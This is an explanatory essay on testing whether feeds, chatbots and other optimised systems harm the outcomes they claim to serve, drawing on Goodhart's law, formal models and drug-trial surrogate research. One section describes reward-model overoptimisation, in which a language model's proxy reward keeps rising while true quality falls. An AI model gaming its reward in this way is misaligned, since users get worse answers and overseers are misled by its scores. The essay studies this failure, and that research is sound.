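# Testing whether deployed optimising systems harm the outcomes they claim to serve

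## What is tested, and the ways a proxy can fail

Many everyday digital systems are optimising systems, meaning software that its makers keep adjusting to raise some number. Engineers tune social media feeds for clicks or viewing time, and chatbots for users' ratings. Tutoring programs may aim at exercises completed, and some hospital risk scores rank patients by predicted cost. Computers can record these numbers easily and immediately. The makers' stated goal, such as well-being, learning or health, is usually slower and harder to measure. Whether raising the number helps, harms or has no effect on that goal is an empirical question.

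A video feed might rank clips by how many minutes a statistical model predicts each viewer will watch, while its maker says that the feed serves viewers' satisfaction with their time. This is a simplified version of YouTube, whose history gives some reason to worry. In a 2021 post on its recommendations, YouTube explained that it treats a click as a strong sign that a viewer will like a video. But its staff learned in 2011 that people often click on videos they do not then watch. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match would click on a thumbnail that appeared to offer footage, find a fan talking in a bedroom, and try the next video. Each of these failed attempts counted as a click. The company added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. Watch time was also an imperfect measure of satisfaction. The post's author admits to having stayed up late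 watching random videos instead of learning a language. By 2021 the company was also asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counted only the time spent on four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime".

In the simplified feed, watch time is the *proxy*, the measurable quantity that engineers tune a system to raise. Viewers' satisfaction with their time is the *outcome*, the human state that the maker says the system serves. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) call the outcome a goal in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. For social media, their example of a goal is entertainment, and the proxy is clicks and time on the platform.

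*Optimisation strength* is how hard engineers tune the system towards the proxy, compared with a stated alternative. A feed that ranks only on predicted minutes is optimised more strongly than one that gives predicted minutes half the weight. Choosing from a million clips instead of a thousand would also increase optimisation strength, because a larger pool contains more extreme cases of whatever keeps people watching. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth illustrates the worry with two curves plotted against "optimization power", in which the proxy keeps rising after true value has started to fall. Formal models give the conditions under which this happens.

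### Worse than what?

The claim that a feed degrades its viewers' satisfaction is incomplete until it states what the feed is being compared with. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (2005) defines an effect as a contrast between the outcomes of two actions in the same person or population. If Y(a) is the outcome under action a, the effect of a compared with b is Y(a) − Y(b), or a ratio of the two. Smoking a pack a day has no single effect on lung cancer, because it can cause the disease relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs.

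Whether a feed harms its viewers also depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, viewers score their satisfaction with an evening out of ten. The average is 5 with no feed, 7 with a feed tuned mildly for watch time, 6 with the same feed tuned hard for watch time, and 8 with the same feed tuned for what viewers say the next morning. The hard-tuned feed makes people one point better off than no feed, one point worse off than the mildly tuned feed, and two points worse off than the feed tuned for what they say the next morning.

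Each comparison is useful for a different decision. A parent who is thinking of banning the feed at home needs the comparison with no system, and the result will depend heavily on what the children do instead. That comparison gives little information about tuning, because removing the feed also removes the videos. An engineer who wonders whether the ranking has gone too far needs the comparison with the same system tuned less hard, which is the only one that shows whether extra optimisation is doing damage. A company or regulator that wants to know whether a better target was available needs the comparison with the same system tuned for something else. A feed can do worse than that alternative without leaving anyone worse off than they would be with no feed.

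*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies a related distinction in a system that suggests places to go. One rule withholds a suggestion if the burden of travel is too likely to outweigh the user's enjoyment, to avoid "absolutely harmful" advice. Another withholds "relatively inferior" suggestions, which fall too far short of the user's best alternative. For example, a restaurant across town may be worth the drive but still be a worse choice than the café on the corner.

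In practice the comparisons are easy to confuse. An engineer who halves the weight on predicted minutes has to move the other half to something else, such as star ratings. The new feed is then tuned less for watch time and more for ratings, and either change could explain an improvement. Public debate is even less precise. The word "amplification" is common in arguments about recommenders and appears in legislation, but Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) point out in *Making Amplification Measurable* that it has no settled definition. One common reading compares the algorithm with a baseline algorithm, while another means only that the system distributed the content. Researchers have had the same difficulty. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) say that earlier evaluations lacked an adequate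 estimate of what a user would have viewed without recommendations.

Nobody can observe the same person spending the same evening both with and without a feed, so experimenters compare groups formed by *random assignment*. Chance decides who gets which version, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck, and any later gap larger than luck would produce is due to the version. In a *withdrawal experiment*, randomly chosen people stop or limit their use of a system, so that usual use can be compared with less use or none. A *reranking experiment* keeps the system but changes how it selects or orders content, which tests the effect of the tuning.

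The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people followed the instruction. If researchers ask 1,000 people to quit the feed and 300 drift back, all 1,000 stay in the quitting group. Dropping the 300 would leave an unusually determined group that was no longer comparable with the control group, which is what randomisation was meant to ensure. To compare results across different questionnaires, researchers express them in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. If satisfaction scores have an SD of two points, a gain of 0.2 points is 0.1 SD. A *demand effect* occurs when participants guess what the study is about and change their answers to suit. Withdrawal experiments are vulnerable to this because participants know they have quit the feed.

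### Fixing the claimed outcome

A tester who chose the outcome after seeing the data could find almost any feed harmful or harmless. The problem is worst for well-being. In *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, Docherty and Biega (2022) sort accounts of well-being into hedonic (feeling good and being satisfied with life), eudaimonic (functioning well and developing one's capacities) and structural (based on circumstances such as income and housing). They cite a count of 45 versions of the eudaimonic account alone, with 63 measures between them. With so many measures, at least one will show harm and another benefit. The obvious remedy is to test the feed against what its operator claims to do for users, and to define what that claim means before seeing the data.

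YouTube states in *Recommendations*, a page on its website, that the system's job is to help people find videos "they want to watch and that will give them value", and it also promises "satisfying viewing experiences". At a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction in February 2026, a lawyer confronted Cristos Goodrow, the company's vice president of engineering, with its old goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that Goodrow, under oath, denied that YouTube is designed to maximise time and told jurors, "It's designed to give people the most value". On his account, the watch-time goal was a measure of user value, as Dinzeo (2026) reports in *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*. A tester cannot accept hours watched as evidence of value, because the link between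 the two is what needs testing.

The tester has to turn such a statement into a question that a viewer can answer. "Satisfying" might mean the rating a viewer gives a video as it ends, or what the same viewer says the next morning about the evening. These answers can differ, and the post about staying up late suggests that the company knows this. *Preregistration*, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the data, stops them from choosing a measure to fit the results. For the running example, a sensible preregistration would record the maker's statement and its date, the wording of the question, and the delay before viewers answer it.

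An operator's own satisfaction survey becomes a proxy too once the operator uses the answers to tune its system. YouTube trains a model on the star ratings it collects, predicts ratings for everyone who did not answer, and feeds the predictions into its ranking. The company checks the predictions against ratings it has held back, which shows whether the model predicts stars well, but not whether viewers who give five stars are glad they spent the evening watching. To find that out, a tester needs either a measure that nobody has used to tune the system or separate evidence of *surrogate validity*, the condition under which an effect on the proxy can stand in for an effect on the outcome.

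Some operators make several claims of very different size. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also says the company wants to help users thrive, and tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. Finishing a task and thriving are both claimed outcomes, but the first is fairly testable and the second is much broader. Returning is an ambiguous proxy, since people return both to things that help them and to things they cannot leave alone. The two outcomes should be scored separately rather than averaged, because a chatbot could easily help users finish tasks without helping them thrive.

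Other documents make no claim about the outcomes a system serves. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a model that helps a conversational AI's developers decide which candidate changes to test in a live experiment. The model's target combines whether a user returns within six hours with engagement over seven days, and the paper states that this target "is not user welfare". A tester would therefore have to look for a claim elsewhere in the operator's statements or, if there is none, choose an outcome and defend the choice. If the tester chooses the outcome, a bad result would still show harm, but not that the operator had broken a promise.

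An operator's claim that it only gives people what they choose is the hardest to test. If it means literally that people watch what they watch, no experiment could refute it, and it implies nothing about benefit. Usually it also means that choices show what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) disputes this with the example of a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all of them may want the host to refill the bowl or to put it somewhere else. Even a well-meaning host cannot tell which from how much has been eaten, though refilling a bowl of salad would probably be safe. A platform that infers what people want from their behaviour has the same problem. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) goes further and argues that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference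 and welfare are related.

The tester can take the operator's appeal to choice seriously and ask viewers for a more considered choice. Viewers can say in advance what they would like from the feed, or say the next day which videos they would have skipped. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) used surveys and feed-building exercises with young American adults, and concluded that ranking by stated preference could usefully complement ranking by engagement. Stated preferences have their own weakness, since people like to think they want more documentaries than they do. But if a feed scores badly against both what viewers choose in the moment and what they endorse afterwards, the operator has no basis left for claiming that it gives them what they want. If the two measures disagree, that is also a result, and the operator has to say which kind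 of preference it claims to serve.

### Decoupling, insufficiency and side routes

If a system does poorly on the agreed outcome, the tuning may or may not be the cause. John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between a proxy and the goal behind it, including partial divergence. Finer distinctions are useful for testing. The literature does not seem to have settled names for the first two failures below, so the definitions given for them are working definitions.

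*Proxy decoupling* occurs when tuning harder for the proxy breaks its link with the outcome, so that the proxy rises while the outcome stays flat or falls. John and colleagues begin with a case from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for rats, and later for rat tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but they let tailless rats go, perhaps to breed, and some people farmed rats for the reward. Because of the bounty, a tail no longer meant a dead rat. The same would happen to the video feed if hard tuning filled it with clips that keep postponing what their titles promise, raising minutes watched but not satisfaction. Decoupling is not inevitable. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, which many viewers disliked, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone.

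In a *sufficiency failure*, raising the proxy helps the outcome but is not enough, because something else the outcome needs is missing. For example, a tutoring program may be tuned to maximise the number of arithmetic exercises a pupil completes. The pupil learns a little from each exercise but still fails the exam, because the questions are written problems and nobody has taught the pupil to read well. Docherty and Biega give reason to expect this failure wherever an operator claims to serve well-being, since they argue that well-being depends in large part on social, cultural and political conditions that no user controls. A feed may help someone in bad housing slightly, and that person may still be unhappy because of the housing.

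Sufficiency failure leaves people unserved without making them worse off. The pupil does no worse than with no program or with one tuned less hard, so the failure is visible only in comparison with a program that teaches reading. Tuning the system less hard is a remedy for decoupling, but in a sufficiency failure it would take away the little help people were getting. A survey that finds heavy users of a feed to be unhappy is equally consistent with decoupling and sufficiency failure, and telling them apart takes an experiment designed for the purpose.

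*Side-route harm* is damage to the outcome through a path that the proxy does not measure. Lost sleep is the clearest example. A viewer may enjoy every video until two in the morning and then regret it all the next day, but an hour watched at one in the morning adds as much to total watch time as an hour watched after dinner. At the Los Angeles trial, Goodrow agreed that children should not lose sleep over YouTube and, as The Star reports, cited the platform's view timers and break prompts as its response. His testimony shows that the company recognises the problem, but it does not show how many children are affected.

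The proxy rises while the outcome falls, as may also happen in decoupling, and the two failures can occur together. They differ in whether viewers value the minutes they spend watching. In decoupling, viewers no longer value what they watch, so the ranking needs to change. When they do value it but are exhausted, a better ranking might keep them up even later.

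## What theory predicts when a proxy is optimised

The worry about proxies is usually called *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Both versions leave open when the breakdown happens and how bad it is. Formal models predict both, but the predictions depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

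### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, each of which should produce a different pattern in the data.

The mildest effect is *regressional*. A proxy score is part outcome and part error, so selecting the highest scorers also selects large errors. If a feed ranks clips by predicted satisfaction, the top clips will please viewers less than predicted, though still more than an average clip would. The shortfall grows as selection gets stricter, but the outcome keeps improving. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

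*Extremal* failure occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the link between proxy and outcome. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit, so the relation between measured wind and storm damage changes where the damage is worst. Similarly, longer viewing might go with greater satisfaction among people who watch for up to an hour a day, but not among people who watch for six. A plot of outcome against proxy would be straight for most of its length and then bend, and data from the ordinary range would not show the bend.

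In *causal* failure, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not improve the outcome. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, without teaching the pupils anything. Autoplay would be another example if it increased watch time by adding minutes that viewers did not value. The proxy and the outcome can be strongly correlated at every level in past data, but an experiment that raises the proxy leaves the outcome unchanged or even lowers it. Drug researchers call the second case the surrogate paradox.

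*Adversarial* failure happens when other people change their behaviour in response to the measure. Examples include the Hanoi residents who cut off rats' tails and uploaders who design thumbnails to win clicks. People need time to learn what a system rewards, so the link between proxy and outcome should hold at launch and weaken later, even if the operator changes nothing. A brief experiment on 1% of viewers could miss this, because it gives uploaders little reason to change what they make.

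The mechanisms often occur together, so a pattern in the data is a clue to the cause and not proof of it.

### When the proxy is the outcome plus noise

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose that each clip has a true value to the viewer, G, and that the system records only a score M = G + ξ, where ξ is noise unrelated to G. Let G and ξ both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of a clip that scores m is then

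E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)) = m/2.

Value and noise have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half the score. The best-scoring clip out of a thousand will score about 4.6 and have a value of about 2.3. The best out of a million will score about 6.9 and have a value of about 3.4. The score overstates the value by more in the second case, but the viewer still gets a better clip, so under these assumptions harder selection never does harm.

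Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero, because their scores barely differ while the noise in those scores still varies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case, since value keeps rising. Finding no correlation between rank and satisfaction within a feed's top twenty clips therefore would not show that the ranking was useless.

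Majka and El-Mhamdi also let the noise depend on the value. If c is the covariance between them, the multiplier of one half becomes (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c). It stays positive if value varies more than noise, as they assume, but can otherwise turn negative. With Var(G) = 1, Var(ξ) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so expected value falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. Clickbait might be an example, if the worst clips have the most inflated scores. Such a proxy is negatively correlated with value even before it is optimised, so the problem would be visible in ordinary data.

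Heavy-tailed noise is more dangerous because the proxy can seem to work very well until selection becomes strict. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as a power law, extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution, where a draw exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) adds power-law noise to an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection tightens, the expected outcome rises, peaks, and then falls back towards 0.5, the average with no selection. If a clip scores 50, at most 1 point comes from its value and the rest is noise, so choosing by score is little better than choosing at random.

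This is proxy decoupling, since hard selection gives a higher proxy and a lower outcome than mild selection. Hard selection still leaves viewers no worse off than a random choice of clips would. The loss can be larger only if the noise depends on the outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the noise has a heavier tail for worse items and the expected outcome falls without limit. If the outcome has a sufficiently heavier tail than the noise, the proxy works very well for the highest-scoring items, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extreme outcome.

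El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough warning from their power-law cases. Even when the proxy and the outcome have a correlation of 0.99, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A feed that picks twenty clips from a million selects the top 0.002%, which is much stricter than either threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, measured and true satisfaction correlate at 0.8, but the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, has a true score of only 986. The best available setting has a true score of 56,539. They do not present the simulation as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a measure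 can correlate well with true satisfaction overall and still lead an optimiser to pick a very poor setting.

### When the proxy leaves something out

Optimising a proxy can also do harm when the proxy has no noise. Suppose that an evening's feed has ten slots to divide between gripping clips (a) and informative clips (b), and that the evening is worth √a + √b to the viewer, so each further clip of one kind adds less than the last. The best split is (5, 5), worth 4.47. If the proxy is an exact count of the gripping clips alone, tuning moves the feed from (5, 5) to (8, 2), worth 4.24, and finally to (10, 0), worth 3.16. The proxy has doubled and the viewer has lost 29% of the value. If the feed had started at (1, 9), worth 4.00, the same tuning would have helped the viewer up to the even split and then done harm.

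In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a world where people care about several attributes but the proxy depends on only some of them. True utility, the proxy and the resources a state of the world requires are all continuous, and each increases with every attribute it depends on. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a minimum. The paper proves that if optimisation of the proxy settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted one, and score higher.

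That end point need not be bad, so the main theorem concerns a further condition, *compactness*, which requires that for every level of utility u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness is equivalent to a guarantee of overoptimisation. This means that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. They illustrate this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, optimisation ends in a net loss.

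Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso about floors. In the ten-slot feed, the number of informative clips cannot go below zero, so the feed's value falls no further than 3.16. If the feed had started with two clips of each kind and six empty slots, worth 2.83, even the lopsided proxy would have improved it. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can clearly fail in those cases too.

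Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its floor. In that case, fully optimising the proxy cannot reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. In that case, fully optimising the proxy leads to a worse state than the starting one. The ten-slot feed satisfies Minimal Balance because its best split includes five informative clips. It satisfies Actual Balance if it starts at (5, 5), but not if it starts with six empty slots. Minimal Balance is therefore relevant when comparing the optimised system with one given a better target, and Actual Balance when comparing it with the system before tuning.

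Neth's conditions are more plausible than compactness, but they are not easy to check. Establishing Actual Balance requires knowing the value of states that nobody has yet seen. The results also describe only the end point of complete optimisation, not the rate of decline, and no company optimises a real feed completely.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the proxy repeatedly so it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. In their model, this gives steady improvement if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Neth replies that the designer needed a proxy because these attributes are hard to measure, and revising it this way would require measuring them.

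### How accurate a proxy has to be

Hard optimisation is safe under one simple condition. Suppose that the proxy is on the same scale as the outcome and never misses it by more than ε, for any policy the system could adopt. The policy with the highest proxy score is then at most 2ε worse than the best one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a short proof. If G is the outcome and M the proxy,

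G(best) ≤ M(best) + ε ≤ M(chosen) + ε ≤ G(chosen) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because the chosen policy has the highest proxy score. If a model predicts viewers' satisfaction to within 0.3 points out of ten for every possible ranking, the ranking with the highest prediction will satisfy them at most 0.6 points less than the best ranking would, however many rankings the engineers search.

A good fit on past data does not establish the bound, because the bound has to hold for every available policy. Past data cover only the rankings that the company has already used, and a strong optimiser is likely to choose one that it has not. Average accuracy also hides rare large errors. If a model is accurate to within 0.1 points on 9,999 candidate rankings and overrates one more by 5 points, its average error is still at most about 0.1, but the optimiser will probably choose the overrated ranking. A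 better check would measure the outcome under the rankings that the optimiser selects.

The bound also applies only to what the target includes. If the target is satisfaction at the end of the evening, even a tiny ε does not rule out exhaustion the next day.

### When choices conflict with preferences

A platform may measure its users' behaviour perfectly and still misinterpret it. Kleinberg and colleagues build a model in which the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, but it can observe only what they do. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the model treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's own.

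After each clip, there is a probability p that the impulsive side is hooked and the user goes straight on to the next one. They call p the *moreishness* of the content. When the impulsive side is not hooked, the reflective side decides whether to stay. It still wants more after each clip with probability q, and once it has had enough, further clips are worth nothing to it. If v is the average value of a wanted clip and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, a user who visits can expect

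clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the overrun. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, raising moreishness alone has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
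| Higher | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the user expects a bad evening and stops opening the app. Engagement rises steadily, peaks exactly where the benefit has fallen to zero, and then drops to zero itself.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user again watches ten clips on average, but the net benefit is 10 instead of 0. The platform cannot tell the two cases apart from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Otherwise the platform needs other evidence, such as users' reports of how long they had wanted to stay. Field tests have since compared ranking by engagement with ranking by stated preference.

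The model assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will turn out, so they never visit at an expected loss. A withdrawal experiment in the model would therefore find no average gain from quitting, even at p = 0.83, where tuning has destroyed the entire benefit. Only a comparison with a feed that is easier to stop watching would reveal that damage. Real users may underestimate how hard it is to stop. If they do, they could keep visiting at a loss, and quitting could make them better off.

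### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers who train language models can trace the whole curve because they can build a stand-in for the true objective. Developers often tune a chatbot to score well on a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its labels and then optimised a language model against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

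They measured optimisation strength by the distance d between the tuned model and the original, where d is the square root of a statistic called KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from its scores, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

with α and β depending on the proxy. With natural logarithms, this curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so anyone who knows the two constants can calculate when to stop. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, which made the gold score predictable. Larger language models gained less from the tuning, but reached their peak at about the same distance. Penalising the model for moving away from the original did not measurably improve the gold score it could reach at a given distance.

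*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the same formula to newer methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and it fitted well, using GPT-4's verdicts as the standard. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law that also accounts for the amount of preference data used to build the proxy. It fitted their experiments with an R² of 97% to 99%, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies built from models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

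The cause of the decline is less clear. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a chatbot can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than before tuning, even with a penalty for moving away from the original. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty makes the chatbot ever more useful. The errors of the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, which seems hard to reconcile with a falling gold score. One possible explanation is that errors are larger for worse answers, whereas their analysis, according to Majka and El-Mhamdi, assumes that error and quality are independent.

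All three curve-fitting studies used another model's evaluations as the reference measure. They show that the rise and fall occurs in working systems and can be predicted when a reference measure is available, but they did not test whether anybody was better off.

### Which side of the peak

A feed's engineers have no gold model for viewers' well-being. The proxy keeps rising after well-being peaks, so their usual charts look the same before and after the peak. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose AI system in advance, and that developers should therefore limit optimisation. They consider serious harm the plausible default under strong optimisation. The models above do not settle whether it is, since light-tailed errors can leave hard selection harmless. But the narrower point, that the peak cannot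 be found in advance, also applies to feeds unless someone has measured the outcome or can justify strong assumptions about the proxy's errors.

Neth considers the natural remedy of stopping when true value starts to fall, but points out that the fall is hard to notice because the effects of optimisation may be delayed and value may be falling for unrelated reasons. Random assignment separates the effects of optimisation from those of unrelated causes, and a long enough follow-up captures the delayed effects.

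The result of an experiment also depends on which settings it compares. In the ten-slot feed, (3, 7) and (7, 3) are both worth 4.38, so an experiment that compared only these two would find that tuning made no difference, although the peak lies between them. Reducing the tuning by one slot is more informative. From (7, 3) it raises the value to 4.45, which shows that the feed was past its peak, and from (3, 7) it lowers the value to 4.24. The gain from (7, 3) is under 2% because the curve is nearly flat around its peak, so an experiment would need a great many viewers to detect it.

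## What drug trials and product tests teach about valid proxies

Measuring an outcome directly can take many participants and a long time, so testers look for a quicker substitute. Medical researchers have used such substitutes, which they call *surrogates*, for decades. A cancer trial, for example, might use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Medicine also has the best-known case of a surrogate that predicted the outcome well but still led researchers to the wrong conclusion about a treatment.

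### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. By the late 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but they did not know whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial set out to test this with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

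The trial's design favoured the surrogate by comparing only patients whose extra beats the drugs could reduce. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable monitor to see whether the extra beats subsided. Of 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 responded and were randomly assigned to drug or placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

The final counts for encainide and flecainide, in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), cover an average of ten months:

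| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The organisers stopped both drugs early and continued testing moricizine in a second trial. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, they ended that trial early too, because moricizine raised cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and seemed unlikely to improve survival later.

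A doctor treating such patients without a placebo group would have seen the extra beats disappear and some high-risk patients die, but could not have known that the drugs caused more than half of the deaths. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks gave no warning either, because they were equally common in both groups. The investigators established the harm even though, in 1991, they still could not say how the drugs killed people.

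Evidence for or against a surrogate comes from particular treatments and people, and may not apply to others. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the year the two drugs were withdrawn from the trial, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that a valid surrogate should meet. Let W be the treatment a person receives, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The criterion is

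Y ⊥ W | S, or equivalently P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

The criterion requires that once we know a person's surrogate value, we learn nothing more about their outcome from knowing which treatment they had. If a feed's surrogate for satisfaction is hours watched, people who watch two hours with a new ranking must be just as satisfied as people who watch two hours with the old one. The heart drugs cannot have met the criterion. They reduced extra beats, and fewer extra beats went with a lower risk of death. If patients with the same number of extra beats had faced the same risk with or without the drugs, the drugs would have reduced deaths, and they did not.

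A surrogate that meets the criterion is statistically *sufficient*, meaning that it accounts for the whole effect of the treatment. This kind of sufficiency has little to do with sufficiency failure. In the tutoring example, the number of exercises completed might account for the program's entire effect on exam marks even though the pupils still fail.

The criterion is hard to verify because checking it requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people, which means running the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Researchers often have an experiment that records the treatment and the surrogate, and separate historical records of the surrogate and the outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, point out that no pattern in two such datasets could contradict the criterion. Even a full trial may be too small to reveal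 a modest violation.

Common causes of the surrogate and the outcome add a further difficulty. In this invented example, a new ranking adds one hour of viewing for everybody, each hour adds one point of satisfaction, and the ranking has no other effect:

| Viewers | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy evenings | 1 hour, score 4 | 2 hours, score 5 |
| Free evenings | 2 hours, score 7 | 3 hours, score 8 |

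The new ranking affects scores only through hours watched, yet the criterion fails. Among people who watch two hours, those with the old ranking score 7 and those with the new one score 5, because only the first group has free evenings. An analyst with only the old records would see scores rise by three points for each extra hour and predict that the new ranking will add three points, when it actually adds one. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes this kind of overestimate in online experiments. Conversely, according to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, a surrogate can satisfy Prentice's criteria in the data without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome.

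### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate that fails the criterion may still get the direction of an effect right, which is often all that a decision needs. The dangerous case is the one where it gets the direction wrong. Suppose that a video app starts sending notifications at night. They raise viewing by 1 hour a week, and each hour adds 2 points to viewers' satisfaction. They also wake people up, which costs 3 points however much anyone watches. The net effect is

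1 × 2 − 3 = −1.

Viewing goes up, and viewing is good for these people, but they end up worse off because they lose 3 points to a side-route harm. Chen, Geng and Jia named this the *surrogate paradox* in 2007. Their paper *Criteria for surrogate end points* showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the accepted definitions.

The paradox can also arise without a second path. Suppose nobody loses sleep, but the notifications lead half the viewers to watch 3 more hours, from which they gain nothing. The other half are annoyed and watch 1 hour less, and losing that hour lowers their satisfaction by 2 points. Average viewing again rises by 1 hour and average satisfaction again falls by 1 point, even though an hour of viewing is still worth something on average.

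*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule the paradox out. With 1 marking the treated group and 0 the control group, they are, for all values s and y:

1. P(Y > y | S = s) increases with s in each group, so a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome.
2. P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s), so the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards and not just its average.
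3. P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s), so treated people do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value.

If all three conditions hold, the treatment moves people towards surrogate values associated with better outcomes, and does not worsen outcomes at any given value. The notifications that wake people violate the third. The ones that annoy half the audience violate the second, at least if everyone watched equally to begin with.

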